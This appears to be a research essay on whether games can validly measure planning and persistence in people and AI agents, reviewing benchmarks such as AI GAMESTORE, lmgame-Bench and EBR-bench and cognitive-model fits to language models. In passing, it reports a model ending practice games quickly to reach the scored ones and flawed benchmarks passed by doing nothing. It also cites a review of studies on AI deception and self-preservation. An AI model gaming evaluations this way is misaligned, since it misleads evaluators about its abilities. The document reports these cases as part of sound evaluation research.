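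Practice affected scores in Cannon Blast too. Among 689 people who played the easy level twice, average planning scores fell from 0.32 to 0.21. Scores at the harder level, which players reached only after a first block, stayed the same. The robot game's developers recommend a practice session before the first real measurement, to get stable scores. In Cannon Blast, this would discard the trials most strongly linked to compulsivity, and Donegan and colleagues suggest longer gaps between sessions instead. The choice depends on whether the game is meant to measure how people approach a new problem or how they behave once they know it.

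### What reproducing an effect can prove

A successful replication is much stronger evidence that a game measures planning if a game that measured something else would be unlikely to show the same effect. Suppose a game that measures planning has an 80 per cent chance of showing the compulsivity effect in a study of a given size. If a game that measures only attentiveness has a 60 per cent chance of showing it, a positive result raises the odds in favour of planning by a third (0.8/0.6). If that chance is only 5 per cent, the same result multiplies the odds by 16 (0.8/0.05).

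In Cannon Blast, several factors other than planning could explain the planning score's links with age, gender, education and compulsivity. The model-free score had the same links. More compulsive players also hit fewer diamonds even when they had a working ball, and taking the shot doesn't involve choosing a container. Both scores predicted better shooting, which Donegan and colleagues interpret as a sign of general attention or engagement.

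A study of patients supports the same conclusion. Gillan, Kalanthroff and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity*, tested 285 people with OCD, generalised anxiety disorder or both. More compulsive patients planned less, but also did worse on a test of abstract reasoning and on a card-sorting test of flexibility. Divided by the spread of scores, the effects are roughly −0.19 for planning, −0.26 for reasoning and −0.32 for the number of card categories completed. Compulsivity was therefore at least as closely related to the rival abilities as to planning. It had no significant link with perseverative errors, in which people keep sorting by an old rule, although these resemble compulsive behaviour more than the other errors do.

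General ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the 2016 result held after controlling for IQ. Carelessness also explains the results poorly, since players with more anxiety and depression hit slightly more diamonds and planned no worse. But this doesn't rule out carelessness, because random answers could inflate scores most for rare symptoms, such as repeated checking.

The effect must also be well supported by evidence. In the 2019 study, patients with an OCD diagnosis did not plan significantly less than those with only an anxiety disorder. *Fronto-striatal structures related with model-based control as an endophenotype for obsessive–compulsive disorder* reports no significant difference between OCD patients and healthy people either (p = 0.098), although patients scored lowest and healthy people highest, with the patients' unaffected siblings in between. That study included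 only 31 healthy people, and most of its patients were medicated, so it could easily have missed a small difference. *OCD Compulsions as Aberrant Integration of Uncertainty* (Geana, Boisseau and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider evidence on cognitive deficits in compulsivity as mixed.

The link with self-reported compulsivity has replicated more consistently than the link with diagnosis. *Compulsivity is linked to reduced adolescent development of goal-directed control* found a correlation of −0.11 at the first assessment and −0.18 at the second, with more than 500 people each time. The link seems to be real but small. If a game fails to reproduce it in 100 people, that is only weak evidence against the game, and a game that shows a correlation of −0.30 in 184 people may also be measuring something else. The evidence for other links between parameters and symptoms, such as those that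 Pike and colleagues explored, is often weaker still, so they are poor standards for judging a new game.

Even a well-established effect can have different causes in two games. *Disrupted state transition learning as a computational marker of compulsivity* attributes weak planning in more compulsive people to trouble learning which action leads where. They updated their beliefs about these transitions too quickly when the transitions were stable and too slowly when they changed. That could explain the effect in the original two-step task, where players have to learn the transitions, but it can't fully explain it in Cannon Blast, where the transitions are shown on the screen. If so, the two games would give matching results while measuring different weaknesses.

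Donegan and colleagues used the known correlates as "ground truth" for choosing between versions of their game. This is a reasonable way to find a sensitive version, but the same correlates can't then serve as independent evidence that the chosen version is valid. They hadn't preregistered the analyses, so the 70:30 version with Drift A needs to be tested on a new group of players.

The most useful effects for validation are ones that the obvious rival explanations can't produce. The Pavlovian bias is a good example because it makes players worse in only two of the four conditions, while inattention should make them worse in all four. The bias can also be seen within a single group of players. That would help evaluators of AI agents, who have no established equivalent of a compulsive group and would have to construct one.

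## What game-based evaluations of AI agents score

Most game-based evaluations of AI agents measure how well the agents play, either by progress, such as levels solved or points earned, or by wins. Chen and Ou (2026), in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*, report that leading language models win that card-based video game over 90 per cent of the time at the easiest setting and up to 20 per cent at the hardest. A few evaluations measure how much an agent improves with practice. All these scores mainly measure ability. An agent that tries many plans can have the same win rate as one that sticks to a single good plan, so a win rate is not evidence that an agent is flexible or persistent.

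### A hundred small games

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, tested how well AI models learn to play games made for people. They took 100 popular games, mostly from Apple's App Store, and had a language model write simplified versions, which they then played and corrected. Each of 106 people played ten of the games for two minutes per game, so about 11 people played each game. Seven models that can read images, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, played every game three times. The models respond too slowly for real-time play, so the game paused every second while they chose their next key presses.

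Ying and colleagues set the median human score in each game to 100, raised any score below 1 to 1, and took the geometric mean across games. Every model averaged less than 10, but few of a model's scores in individual games were near its average. Models made almost no progress in 30 to 40 per cent of the games, and typically scored 10 to 30 in the rest. A model that scores 1 in 35 games and 25 in the other 65 averages 8.1, about the same as a model that scores 8 in every game. The average also depends on the minimum score. If the first model scored 0 in those 35 games before the adjustment, a minimum of 0.1 would lower its average to 3.6.

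These models are several releases old, so the gap with people may have narrowed. The validity checks are still useful, and more thorough than most:

- After playing one of ten adapted games, 25 people compared it with clips of the original and of an unrelated game. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the similarity of the mechanics at 86 for the original and 17 for the other game.
- Three of the researchers independently rated how much each game demanded of seven capabilities, such as memory and planning. Their agreement was 0.81 overall, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.56 for the least reliable capability.
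- The models' rankings on six capabilities correlated between 0.66 and 0.90 with their rankings on related benchmarks. Planning, for example, correlated 0.82 with Blocksworld, a test of planning how to restack blocks.

The correlations are convergent evidence, but Ying and colleagues don't report the discriminant half of Campbell and Fiske's test, which would check whether planning in the games correlates more with Blocksworld than with memory or vision benchmarks. The models' overall ranking correlated 0.94 with a general index of AI capability, higher than any of the six specific correlations. The simplest explanation for these results is that more capable models do better at everything. Ying and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because it comes from only seven models, and the differences between the top six were not statistically significant.

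In a puzzle about sorting coloured liquids, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour liquid onto a different colour, which the rules forbid. This could be persistence, a habit of repeating moves, but the model also sometimes described a half-full tube as empty, so it may have misread the picture each time. Either cause would produce the same low score.

### Six familiar games, with and without help

*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models play six well-known games: Super Mario Bros, Tetris, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), 2048 (merging numbered tiles), Candy Crush and the courtroom game Ace Attorney. The models played with and without a harness, which is supporting software that connects a model to a game. The harness in this study can describe the board in text, keep a history of recent moves and add written lessons from past mistakes.

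In an earlier version of the paper, *lmgame-Bench* (2025), 40 per cent of runs without the harness failed to beat random play, while 87 per cent of runs with the harness beat it. The text description alone raised the average number of boxes that o4-mini placed in Sokoban from 1.3 to 5.3, while the memory module alone made no difference. In 2048, Llama 4 Maverick scored 45 without the harness and 98 with the memory module alone, compared with 100 for random play. An agent could score below random play by repeating a move that no longer shifts any tiles. In a talk on the benchmark, Hu and colleagues list repeated, uncorrected mistakes among the reasons that models play badly without a harness.

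A harness can therefore change how persistent an agent looks without changing the model. In *lmgame-Bench*, the model o3 also wrote the lessons for every player, so a player's score with the harness partly reflects o3's ability.

### What do the correlations converge on?

Hu and colleagues ranked eight of the models on the games and on 20 other benchmarks, then correlated the rankings. Sokoban correlated strongly with mathematics and coding, and Ace Attorney with a language test. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that each game draws on its own mix of known capabilities.

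But eight models are too few to show this. The usual method for finding the uncertainty of a correlation $r$ from $n$ cases converts it to

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. A correlation of 0.7 gives $z = 0.87$, and eight models give a standard error of 0.45. The 95 per cent interval for $z$ runs from −0.01 to 1.74, which converts back to correlations from about 0 to 0.94. For rank correlations it is slightly wider. The data would thus be compatible with no relationship at all or with a nearly perfect one. With 100 models, the interval would be 0.58 to 0.79.

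Even these figures hold only if the models are independent, and four of the eight came from OpenAI. Hu and colleagues also had 100 correlations to choose from, between 20 benchmarks and the five games that remained after they left out Super Mario Bros because its scores were too variable. If the games were unrelated to the benchmarks, two or three of those correlations would probably exceed 0.7 by chance.

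Hu and colleagues also predicted each game's ranking from the models' rankings in five areas: language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. The predictions correlated 0.93 with the actual ranking for Sokoban and 0.83 to 0.86 for Tetris, Ace Attorney and Candy Crush. However, each prediction fitted five weights and a constant to eight data points. In an ordinary regression of that size, five sets of random numbers would produce a correlation of about 0.85. None of the published weights is negative, and if the method ruled out negative weights, the chance figure would be lower. For 2048 the correlation was only 0.25 and the weight on coding was zero, which gives little support to the statement in *lmgame-Bench* that mathematics and coding drive performance in that game.

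Even if the correlation between Sokoban and mathematics scores really is 0.7, general ability alone could produce it. If each correlates 0.84 with general ability and they have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.7. To show that Sokoban measures something more specific, Hu and colleagues would need to test enough models to hold general ability constant and see what correlation remains. A measure of persistence should pass a stricter test, since there is no obvious reason for persistent agents to be better at mathematics.

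### Training on one game

Training a model on a game and seeing what else improves tests more directly what the game has in common with other tasks. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on simplified versions of either Sokoban or Tetris. The table gives success rates in per cent. WebShop is a simulated online shop, GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and BIRD tests the writing of database queries.

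| Test | Untrained | Trained on Sokoban | Trained on Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, small board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one type of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, shown as a table | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Training on Sokoban more than doubled the model's success in Sokoban but did not improve its performance on mathematics (GSM8K) or database queries (BIRD). The model had little room to improve on GSM8K, but it had plenty on BIRD, where its scores fell. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Sokoban measures the same ability as mathematics and coding tests. Models that are good at Sokoban may also be good at mathematics simply because their developers made them better at both.

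Some of the gains in planning and shopping may come from learning to cope with the prompt format, which required the model to write out its reasoning before acting. Without that requirement, the untrained model's success rate was 37.9 per cent instead of 7.0 in WebShop, and 21.1 per cent instead of 11.3 in small-board Sokoban. When neither training nor testing required written reasoning, training on Sokoban raised these rates only to 43.8 and 24.6 per cent, and gains that small could be chance in a test of 256 cases. Hu and colleagues point out that the format can't explain all of the improvement, because the trained model scored 29.5 per cent in Blocksworld, far above the untrained model's results in either format (9.0 and 12.8).

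The experiment concerns skills, but the same method could test a disposition. Evaluators could train an agent to persist in one game and see whether it then persists in others, including games where persistence lowers its score.

### Ten attempts at one board game

Improvement over repeated play seems closer to a disposition, since it depends on what an agent does with experience. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests for such improvement. Models repeatedly play the opening of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based wilderness exploration game, and can complete up to 21 objectives each time. In July 2026, leading models showed no improvement over as many as 30 playthroughs and scored far below an expert's score of 20.

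That result is now out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the current version, in which a model plays eight practice games and two scored games, and the better score counts. The model can keep notes between games. To measure learning, Epoch AI subtracts from this the same model's score in a separate run without practice. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting and other leading models two or three. More recently, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* describes Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

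The comparison with people is approximate. People can't start again without their experience, so Epoch AI measures their learning as the difference between their first two games and their scored games. People might explore more in early games that they know don't count, which would exaggerate their improvement. Epoch AI saw no sign of this in the records.

A gain in score is also different from a learning rate. In its *EBR-bench update* (2026), Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card, and Epoch AI has since banned it. One such discovery can greatly raise an agent's score, even if the agent responds slowly to most outcomes.

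Counting the better of two games also rewards inconsistency. If scores follow a normal distribution, the better of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. An agent whose scores have a standard deviation of three objectives therefore gains about 1.7 objectives, compared with 0.6 for an agent with a standard deviation of one. An agent could then appear more skilled because it prefers risky strategies.

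Scores also depend on how the software handles memory. When a model's record of play gets too long, the software replaces it with a summary. Summarising earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 12. These effects are as large as most of the gains from practice. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch AI, also found that agents left contradictions in their notes, and suggested making them reorganise the notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it wants to measure a model's "ability and propensity" to do this unprompted. That is a reasonable aim, but a single score doesn't distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of propensity.

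The July report also includes measures of how the agents played. Before each game, players choose one of 32 broad types of card deck, and the models mostly reused the same few. They also took on 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. These measures come closer to describing style but are just as easy to misread. Gemini 3.1 Pro had very low fatigue in some practice games because it was ending them as fast as possible to get to the ones that counted, which could be mistaken for careful play.

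ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes another way to score learning, by counting the actions an agent needs to complete an unfamiliar game. According to R&D World, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels it completed in one run. An agent that needs few actions has worked out the game efficiently, but the count alone doesn't show whether it explored widely or tested one idea at a time.

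### How often do evaluators check validity?

Two reviews from 2026 suggest that the checks in *AI GAMESTORE* are unusual. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. Caban selected the papers to illustrate different problems, so this proportion isn't an estimate for the whole field, and agreement between raters is only a first step towards validity. Caban also cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. In one of these, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline-booking tasks.

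*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the validity of 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation. It considered whether each study's test measures the property, whether it covers the whole property, and whether the results apply outside the test. No study did well enough to support a firm conclusion that a property was present, and none scored highly on whether its results apply outside the test. The studies covered models released up to mid-2025 and were not mainly about games, but the same three questions apply when evaluators infer persistence from a game.

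### What a game would have to log

Researchers can't fit a choice model to a final score, or even to a running total. They need a record of each decision that includes:

- the options open to the agent, with a rule for when two options count as the same
- the choice the agent submitted and the action the game carried out, which may differ if the software misreads a reply
- the outcome of that choice, and how much of it the agent could see
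- everything the agent had in view, including instructions, past moves, notes and summaries
- when each run started, and when the rules or reward chances changed

Some of this already exists. The harness in *lmgame-Bench* gives the model a list of recent states, actions and rewards, and Ying and colleagues recorded scores throughout each game. Defining the options is harder. Choosing A twice in a bandit task means repeating a choice, but pressing "left" twice in Sokoban may only be the way to reach a box. A persistence parameter fitted to key presses would therefore describe the layout of the level rather than a tendency to repeat choices.

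Higher-level decisions can be more suitable. Choosing a deck in Earthborne Rangers resembles a bandit task with 32 options, where the reward is the number of objectives completed. But a run of ten playthroughs contains only nine chances to repeat or change a deck, and five such runs contain 45. A typical bandit task for people has 100 to 200 choices between two to four options. A long, complicated game can therefore produce a lot of data but too few comparable choices to estimate even one parameter.

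## What cognitive models find when fitted to language models

Games designed for psychology experiments avoid this shortage of comparable choices because every trial offers the same few options. Several research groups have had language models play such games and fitted the cognitive models psychologists use for people to their choices. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results matter here mainly as tests of the method.

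*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,099 language-model runs with 251 people in two strategic games. The study aimed to measure mentalization, the ability to infer what others believe and intend and to act on those inferences.

### The inspection game

The player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk on each of 150 trials. An employer chooses at the same time whether to inspect. In effect, the player earns 50 points for working when inspected or shirking when not inspected, and nothing otherwise. The employer is a program that tracks how often the player works and accounts for how its own choices affect the player. When a player almost always shirked, the program inspected on about 64 per cent of trials. A player who decides by tossing a coin earns 25 points a trial on average, whatever the employer does.

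Sohail and colleagues fitted four models:

- reinforcement learning, in which the player learns the values of working and shirking from its own payoffs and ignores the employer
- fictitious play, in which the player estimates from the employer's past choices how likely an inspection is, and responds to that
- influence play, in which the player also allows for how its own choices will change the employer's
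- a mixed-equilibrium model, in which the player works at a fixed rate and learns nothing

The influence model updates $P$, the estimated chance that the employer won't inspect, after every trial:

$$P \leftarrow P + \eta(o - P) + \kappa(w - \hat{w})$$

Here $o$ is 1 if the employer did not inspect and 0 if it did, and $w$ is 1 if the player worked and 0 if it shirked. $\hat{w}$ is the player's guess at how likely the employer thought the player was to work. $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\kappa$ is the weight on the employer's reaction. If $\kappa$ is 0, the model reduces to fictitious play. A player with a high $\kappa$ switches often, because after working it expects the employer to relax, and after shirking it expects an inspection.

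None of the four cognitive models has a persistence parameter, so the study could not have found persistence even in language models that rarely changed their choice.

### Asking for a prediction first

Three language models played with both a plain prompt and one that asked them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. GPT-5, which already reasons before answering, played only with the plain prompt. In each run, the model had access to the last ten trials.

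| Player | Best model, plain prompt | Earnings per trial | Best model, prediction prompt | Earnings per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning | 18.0 | Fictitious play | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No learning | 14.2 | Influence play | 22.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reinforcement learning | 18.5 | Influence play | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | Influence play | 26.6 | – | – |
| People | Influence play | 27 | – | – |

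Sohail and colleagues conclude that the prediction prompt induced more sophisticated reasoning. The model comparison responded to a known change in how the agents made their choices, which is encouraging. But an agent that predicts its opponent's move and then responds to the prediction is doing roughly what fictitious play describes, so the result partly follows from the prompt itself.

The higher earnings are also weak evidence of better reasoning about the employer. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance. DeepSeek predicted them at chance and earned what it would have by flipping a coin, and Gemini did worse on both measures. DeepSeek had been easy to exploit because it shirked on almost every trial, and it probably earned more simply because it stopped doing so.

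The finding for people is less secure than it looks in the table. Over about 10,000 human choices, the influence model's estimated log-likelihood for new data was only 60 higher than the no-learning model's, with a standard error of 26. This means the typical probability it gave each choice was less than one per cent higher. For GPT-5, the difference in log-likelihood was 1,153 over 15,000 choices.

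### Simulating the winning models

Sohail and colleagues then ran a generative check on each winning model. The table gives percentages of trials.

| Player | Winning model | Worked: real | Worked: simulated | Switched: real | Switched: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning | 1.4 | 66.2 | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reinforcement learning | 4.8 | 59.1 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
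| DeepSeek, prediction prompt | Fictitious play | 39.6 | 34.2 | 39.3 | 39.6 |
| Gemini, prediction prompt | Influence play | 23.4 | 26.1 | 22.3 | 29.2 |
| GPT-4.1, prediction prompt | Influence play | 46.6 | 43.6 | 69.6 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5 | Influence play | 34.3 | 32.4 | 53.1 | 42.6 |
| People | Influence play | 33.6 | 35.2 | 45.5 | 47.9 |

With the plain prompt, DeepSeek switched less than once per game on average, so its record contains almost no information about how it responds to being rewarded for working. The reinforcement-learning model could still predict the next choice well from DeepSeek's real history of shirking, but when simulated on its own, it drifted towards working and earned 27 points a trial, against DeepSeek's 18. From the model comparison alone, one might have concluded that DeepSeek was learning from reward, when it was doing nearly the same thing on every trial.

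The check covered the work rate, the switch rate and earnings, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A fit passed on a measure if more than 97.5 per cent of the simulated discrepancies were within 0.05 of zero. The fit to people passed on all three measures. Of the six language-model fits, only the one for GPT-4.1 with the prediction prompt did. GPT-5's fitted model switched too rarely, which would matter to anyone using it to study persistence.

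Sohail and colleagues also tested whether the influence model's parameters tracked simpler measures of behaviour. In people, as predicted, a higher $\kappa$ was associated with more switching and higher earnings, and a higher $\eta$ was associated with following the employer's last move. In language models, these relationships held only partly, and runs of the same model differed so little that Sohail and colleagues consider these results interpretable only for people.

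Even the human result isn't strong evidence of construct validity, which this test is said to assess. The parameters and the switch rates come from the same 150 choices, and the equation makes a player with a high $\kappa$ switch more. I'd want to see $\kappa$ predict behaviour in a different game.

### Rock-paper-scissors

The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs. The simplest followed its own past moves, the next played to beat a player of that kind, and the third played to beat the second. People played 40 rounds against each. Each language-model run faced only one opponent, so Sohail and colleagues combined three runs into one "participant".

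GPT-5 outscored people against every opponent, and was the only player whose scores rose as the opponents became more sophisticated. The same cognitive model best fitted people and DeepSeek with the plain prompt. In this model, the player keeps revising its belief about how deeply the opponent reasons. With the prediction prompt, the simpler fictitious play model fitted DeepSeek best, but DeepSeek's overall score did not change significantly.

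With the prediction prompt, DeepSeek's best-fitting model became fictitious play in both games, which was more complex than the previous model in one game and simpler in the other. This suggests that the comparison reflected the procedure in the prompt more than any depth of reasoning characteristic of DeepSeek.

### Sampling evidence from four buttons

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) reproduced behaviour more successfully in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. In their task, one of four buttons lights up red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Only the final answer earns points, which separates gathering evidence from using it. Up to three buttons are unavailable in each round. This helps to distinguish habit from judgement, because a player that can't press its favourite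 button has to press its next choice.

Guiomar and colleagues had 46 people play 100 games each and tested language models in 36 conditions, including eight models at both low and high reasoning effort. They measured how many percentage points of success each player lost by choosing uninformative buttons (sampling) and by drawing the wrong conclusion from what they had seen (inference). People lost 1.5 points through sampling and 5.8 through inference, while language models at high effort lost an average of 5.1 through sampling and 2.9 through inference.

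The fitted model gives each button $k$ a score during sampling, and a higher score makes the player more likely to press it:

$$\text{score}_k = m\frac{n}{T}h_k + \log \omega_k + \gamma i_k - \theta(1 - v_k)$$

Here $h_k$ is the remembered evidence for the button, and another parameter sets whether early or late evidence counts more in that memory. $T$ is the number of rounds, and $n$ is one more than the number of observations so far. Evidence therefore counts for more as the game goes on, at a rate set by $m$. $\omega_k$ is a fixed preference for the button. $i_k$ is 1 if the player pressed it last, so $\gamma$ is a persistence parameter. $v_k$ is 1 if the button is available, and $\theta$ is the penalty if it isn't.

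This model predicted the held-out choices of people, every language-model condition and an optimal program better than each player's overall choice frequencies did. That baseline was easy to beat, but the model also passed harder tests. Its parameters could be recovered from simulated data, although the memory parameter was hard to estimate for players who chose almost at random. Across all 38 players, simulated and real losses correlated at 0.75 for sampling and 0.95 for inference.

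The persistence parameter is nevertheless hard to interpret, because it can be high for a player that has no habit of repeating choices. The optimal program always presses the available button that is most likely to be biased, so it returns to a button only when the evidence favours it. Yet its fitted persistence was 0.65, enough to nearly double the odds of repeating a choice, compared with 0.06 for people.

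The likely cause is the term $n/T$, which assumes that evidence has little influence early in a game. The optimal program follows the evidence fully from the start, and $\gamma$ probably compensates for the difference. The human figure may also mislead, because Guiomar and colleagues fitted all 46 people as one player, so tendencies to repeat and to alternate could cancel out. The fit also didn't allow $\gamma$ to fall below 0.05, so it couldn't represent a player who alternates.

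GPT-5's persistence parameter fell from 1.45 at low reasoning effort to 0.05 at high effort, so an evaluator who called GPT-5 persistent would have to specify the effort setting.

Guiomar and colleagues also looked for signs of the fitted memory inside an open model, gpt-oss-20b. They recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally, in an example game where the evidence first favoured button C and then button A. At high effort, the activations moved from the pattern associated with choosing C to the pattern for A. At low effort, they stayed near the pattern for C, as the fitted memory parameter predicted. This is a correlation in a single game, but such evidence could help decide between two cognitive models that fit the choices equally well.

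### Gambling and card sorting

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models with 360 people on three standard psychological tasks, with 120 people per task. The models mostly matched or outscored people, but their fitted parameters and patterns of choice differed from people's, and some of these differences are easy to misread.

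In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw from four decks of cards, two of which pay less per draw but more in the long run. All five language models outscored people and had higher "learning rates", which Li and colleagues interpret as stronger reliance on accumulated past outcomes. Li and colleagues used a decay rule, in which the learning rate sets how much of its old value an option keeps. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a high learning rate means weaker reliance on accumulated past outcomes, so the two rates aren't comparable.

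In the Cambridge Gambling Task, players see ten boxes, each red or blue, guess which colour hides a coin, and bet part of their score. People bet more when the odds were better. Language models adjusted their bets much less, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90 per cent of their score at all odds. Always making the largest bet on the likelier colour maximises the expected score in this version of the task, so a language model that bets this way may be maximising its score. In people, a failure to adjust bets is associated with addiction and depression, but that clinical interpretation doesn't carry over to such a model.

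The Wisconsin Card Sorting Task comes closest to testing persistence. Players match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning after eight correct matches in a row. People made more non-perseverative errors than perseverative ones. Four of the five language models showed the reverse, which might suggest that they keep applying old rules.

However, we should expect this error pattern from any player who makes few mistakes. Li and colleagues count any use of the old rule after a change as a perseverative error, and nobody can avoid the first one. The player then has two other rules to try and picks the wrong one half the time. If each response clearly identifies one rule, even a perfect player would make about six perseverative errors and four others in 64 rounds. All five language models also had higher fitted sensitivity to punishment than people, which suggests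 that they switch quickly after an error.

Li and colleagues checked that their fitting software had converged, meaning that repeated searches agreed on the estimates, but a model that is wrong for the player can also converge. Their main article reports neither parameter recovery nor a generative check, so the choices, such as the nearly constant bets, are better evidence than the fitted parameters that language models learn differently from people.

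### Predicting choices and generating them

Centaur, the language model trained on people's choices, reverses the roles, because the AI system is the model and people are the players it should reproduce. The same distinction between predicting and generating applies, and Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on both in three tasks.

In the reversal task, Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated Rescorla–Wagner learner better than Llama 3.1 did, the language model from which Centaur was built. But when each model played on its own, Llama's behaviour was closer to the learner's. In some runs Centaur never switched, and in others it hovered around 50 per cent, as if choosing at random.

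The second task was the Horizon task, one of those Centaur was trained on. People explore more in this task when they have six free choices ahead of them than when they have one. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a fitted learning model, but didn't show this effect in its own play. In card sorting, which it wasn't trained on, it predicted people's choices less well than a specialised model and made many more errors than people did. These included perseverative errors, counted only when a player repeats a category after feedback that it is wrong, which a perfect player never does. This definition is stricter than Li and colleagues'.

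*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) shows how a model can predict a player's choices well without relying on the information the player used. Xie simulated players of a four-option bandit who followed the rewards they had received, apart from some random choices. A version of Llama trained on their choices without the rewards still gave the next choice a typical probability of 0.62, compared with 0.68 when rewards were included and 0.25 for guessing. Past choices contain much of the information needed to predict the next one because players tend to stay with options that have rewarded them.

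Xie then took the version trained with rewards and replaced the rewards in each player's record with another player's. The typical probability of the recorded choices fell from 0.70 to 0.09 under the true choice rule, but only from 0.68 to 0.56 under Llama, so Llama's predictions depended on reward much less than the players' choices did. A simple reinforcement-learning model predicted the original choices less well than Llama, but its response to the swapped rewards was closer to the true rule's. In a second task, where nearby locations had similar rewards, Llama did better on both measures. Good prediction of choices therefore doesn't show whether a model responds to reward as the players do.

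### Which links the studies tested

Across the fits to language models, the first links of the validation chain received uneven attention:

| Task | Parameter recovery | Generative check |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection game | Not reported | One of six language-model fits passed in full |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Good to excellent | Not reported |
| Four buttons | Good, except for memory in near-random players | Mostly good match |
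| Gambling and card sorting | Not reported | Not reported |

There is much less evidence on stability. Li and colleagues varied the prompts, sampling settings and scoring for GPT-4o in up to 19 ways per task and found similar patterns of choice each time. This suggests that GPT-4o's choices are stable, but it doesn't show whether differences between models would persist on a retest. GPT-5's results changed with reasoning effort, which suggests that those differences might not persist when settings change.

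Almost no research has tested whether parameter estimates agree between tasks. Li and colleagues used three cognitive models, one for each task, and each had a parameter for choice consistency, which resembles inverse temperature. On this parameter, o4-mini scored higher than people in all three tasks. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than people in the Iowa and Cambridge gambling tasks but not in card sorting. The other three language models scored higher than people in the Iowa task and card sorting but not in the Cambridge task. These results only hint that the order changes from task to task, because they cover just five language models and the three parameters were defined differently.

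The parameters may also add little information beyond performance. In the four-button task, the parameter for how strictly the final answer follows the evidence accounted for 63 per cent of the variance in language models' inference losses. Persistence was highest among several of the weakest players. Guiomar and colleagues did not test whether persistence predicts anything once performance is held constant. None of these studies tested whether an agent with a high persistence parameter also persists in a different kind of task.

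## What counts as an individual among AI agents

To find out whether agents that persist in one game also persist in another, researchers need a set of agents that differ in persistence. Convergent and discriminant evidence consists of correlations, which depend on differences between subjects. In studies of people, each person is one subject, but studies of language models have no such convention. Sohail and colleagues counted 2,099 runs of four models as participants, Guiomar and colleagues fitted each combination of model and reasoning setting as one player, and Li and colleagues compared five models.

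*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) asks whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary or a population in which each answer comes from a new individual. The choice matters because, as *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) points out, nobody can validate a test on a single individual. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, finds that researchers use both views, sometimes only implicitly.

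Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, argues that the unit of analysis depends on the question. The unit is the model in a comparison of models, the prompt condition in a study of prompts, and the run in a test of repeatability. Counting every response as an independent participant is an error called pseudoreplication. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), nine models answered 157 questions five times in each of two languages. That makes 14,130 planned answers and 90 complete tests, but any claim about how models differ rests on nine cases.

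### Five candidates

| Unit | What varies | What a correlation between two games would support |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one model | Random sampling of replies, luck in the game | Something carries over within a run, such as a record of earlier play |
| One model under different prompts | Instructions, such as a persona | Instructions shift behaviour in both games together |
| Training runs with different random seeds | Starting weights, order of the data | Chance events in training produce tendencies that appear in both games |
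| Checkpoints (saved stages) of one training run | Amount of training | Behaviour in the two games changes together during training |
| Models from different developers | Data, size, design, training methods | Models that persist in one game tend to persist in the other |

Repeated runs are the easiest option to use and the least useful for this purpose. If every game starts in a fresh conversation, the seventh run of one game and the seventh run of the other share only the model, so the expected correlation between games across runs is zero, however persistent the model is. Playing both games in one conversation can produce a correlation, but it may come from the record of the first game.

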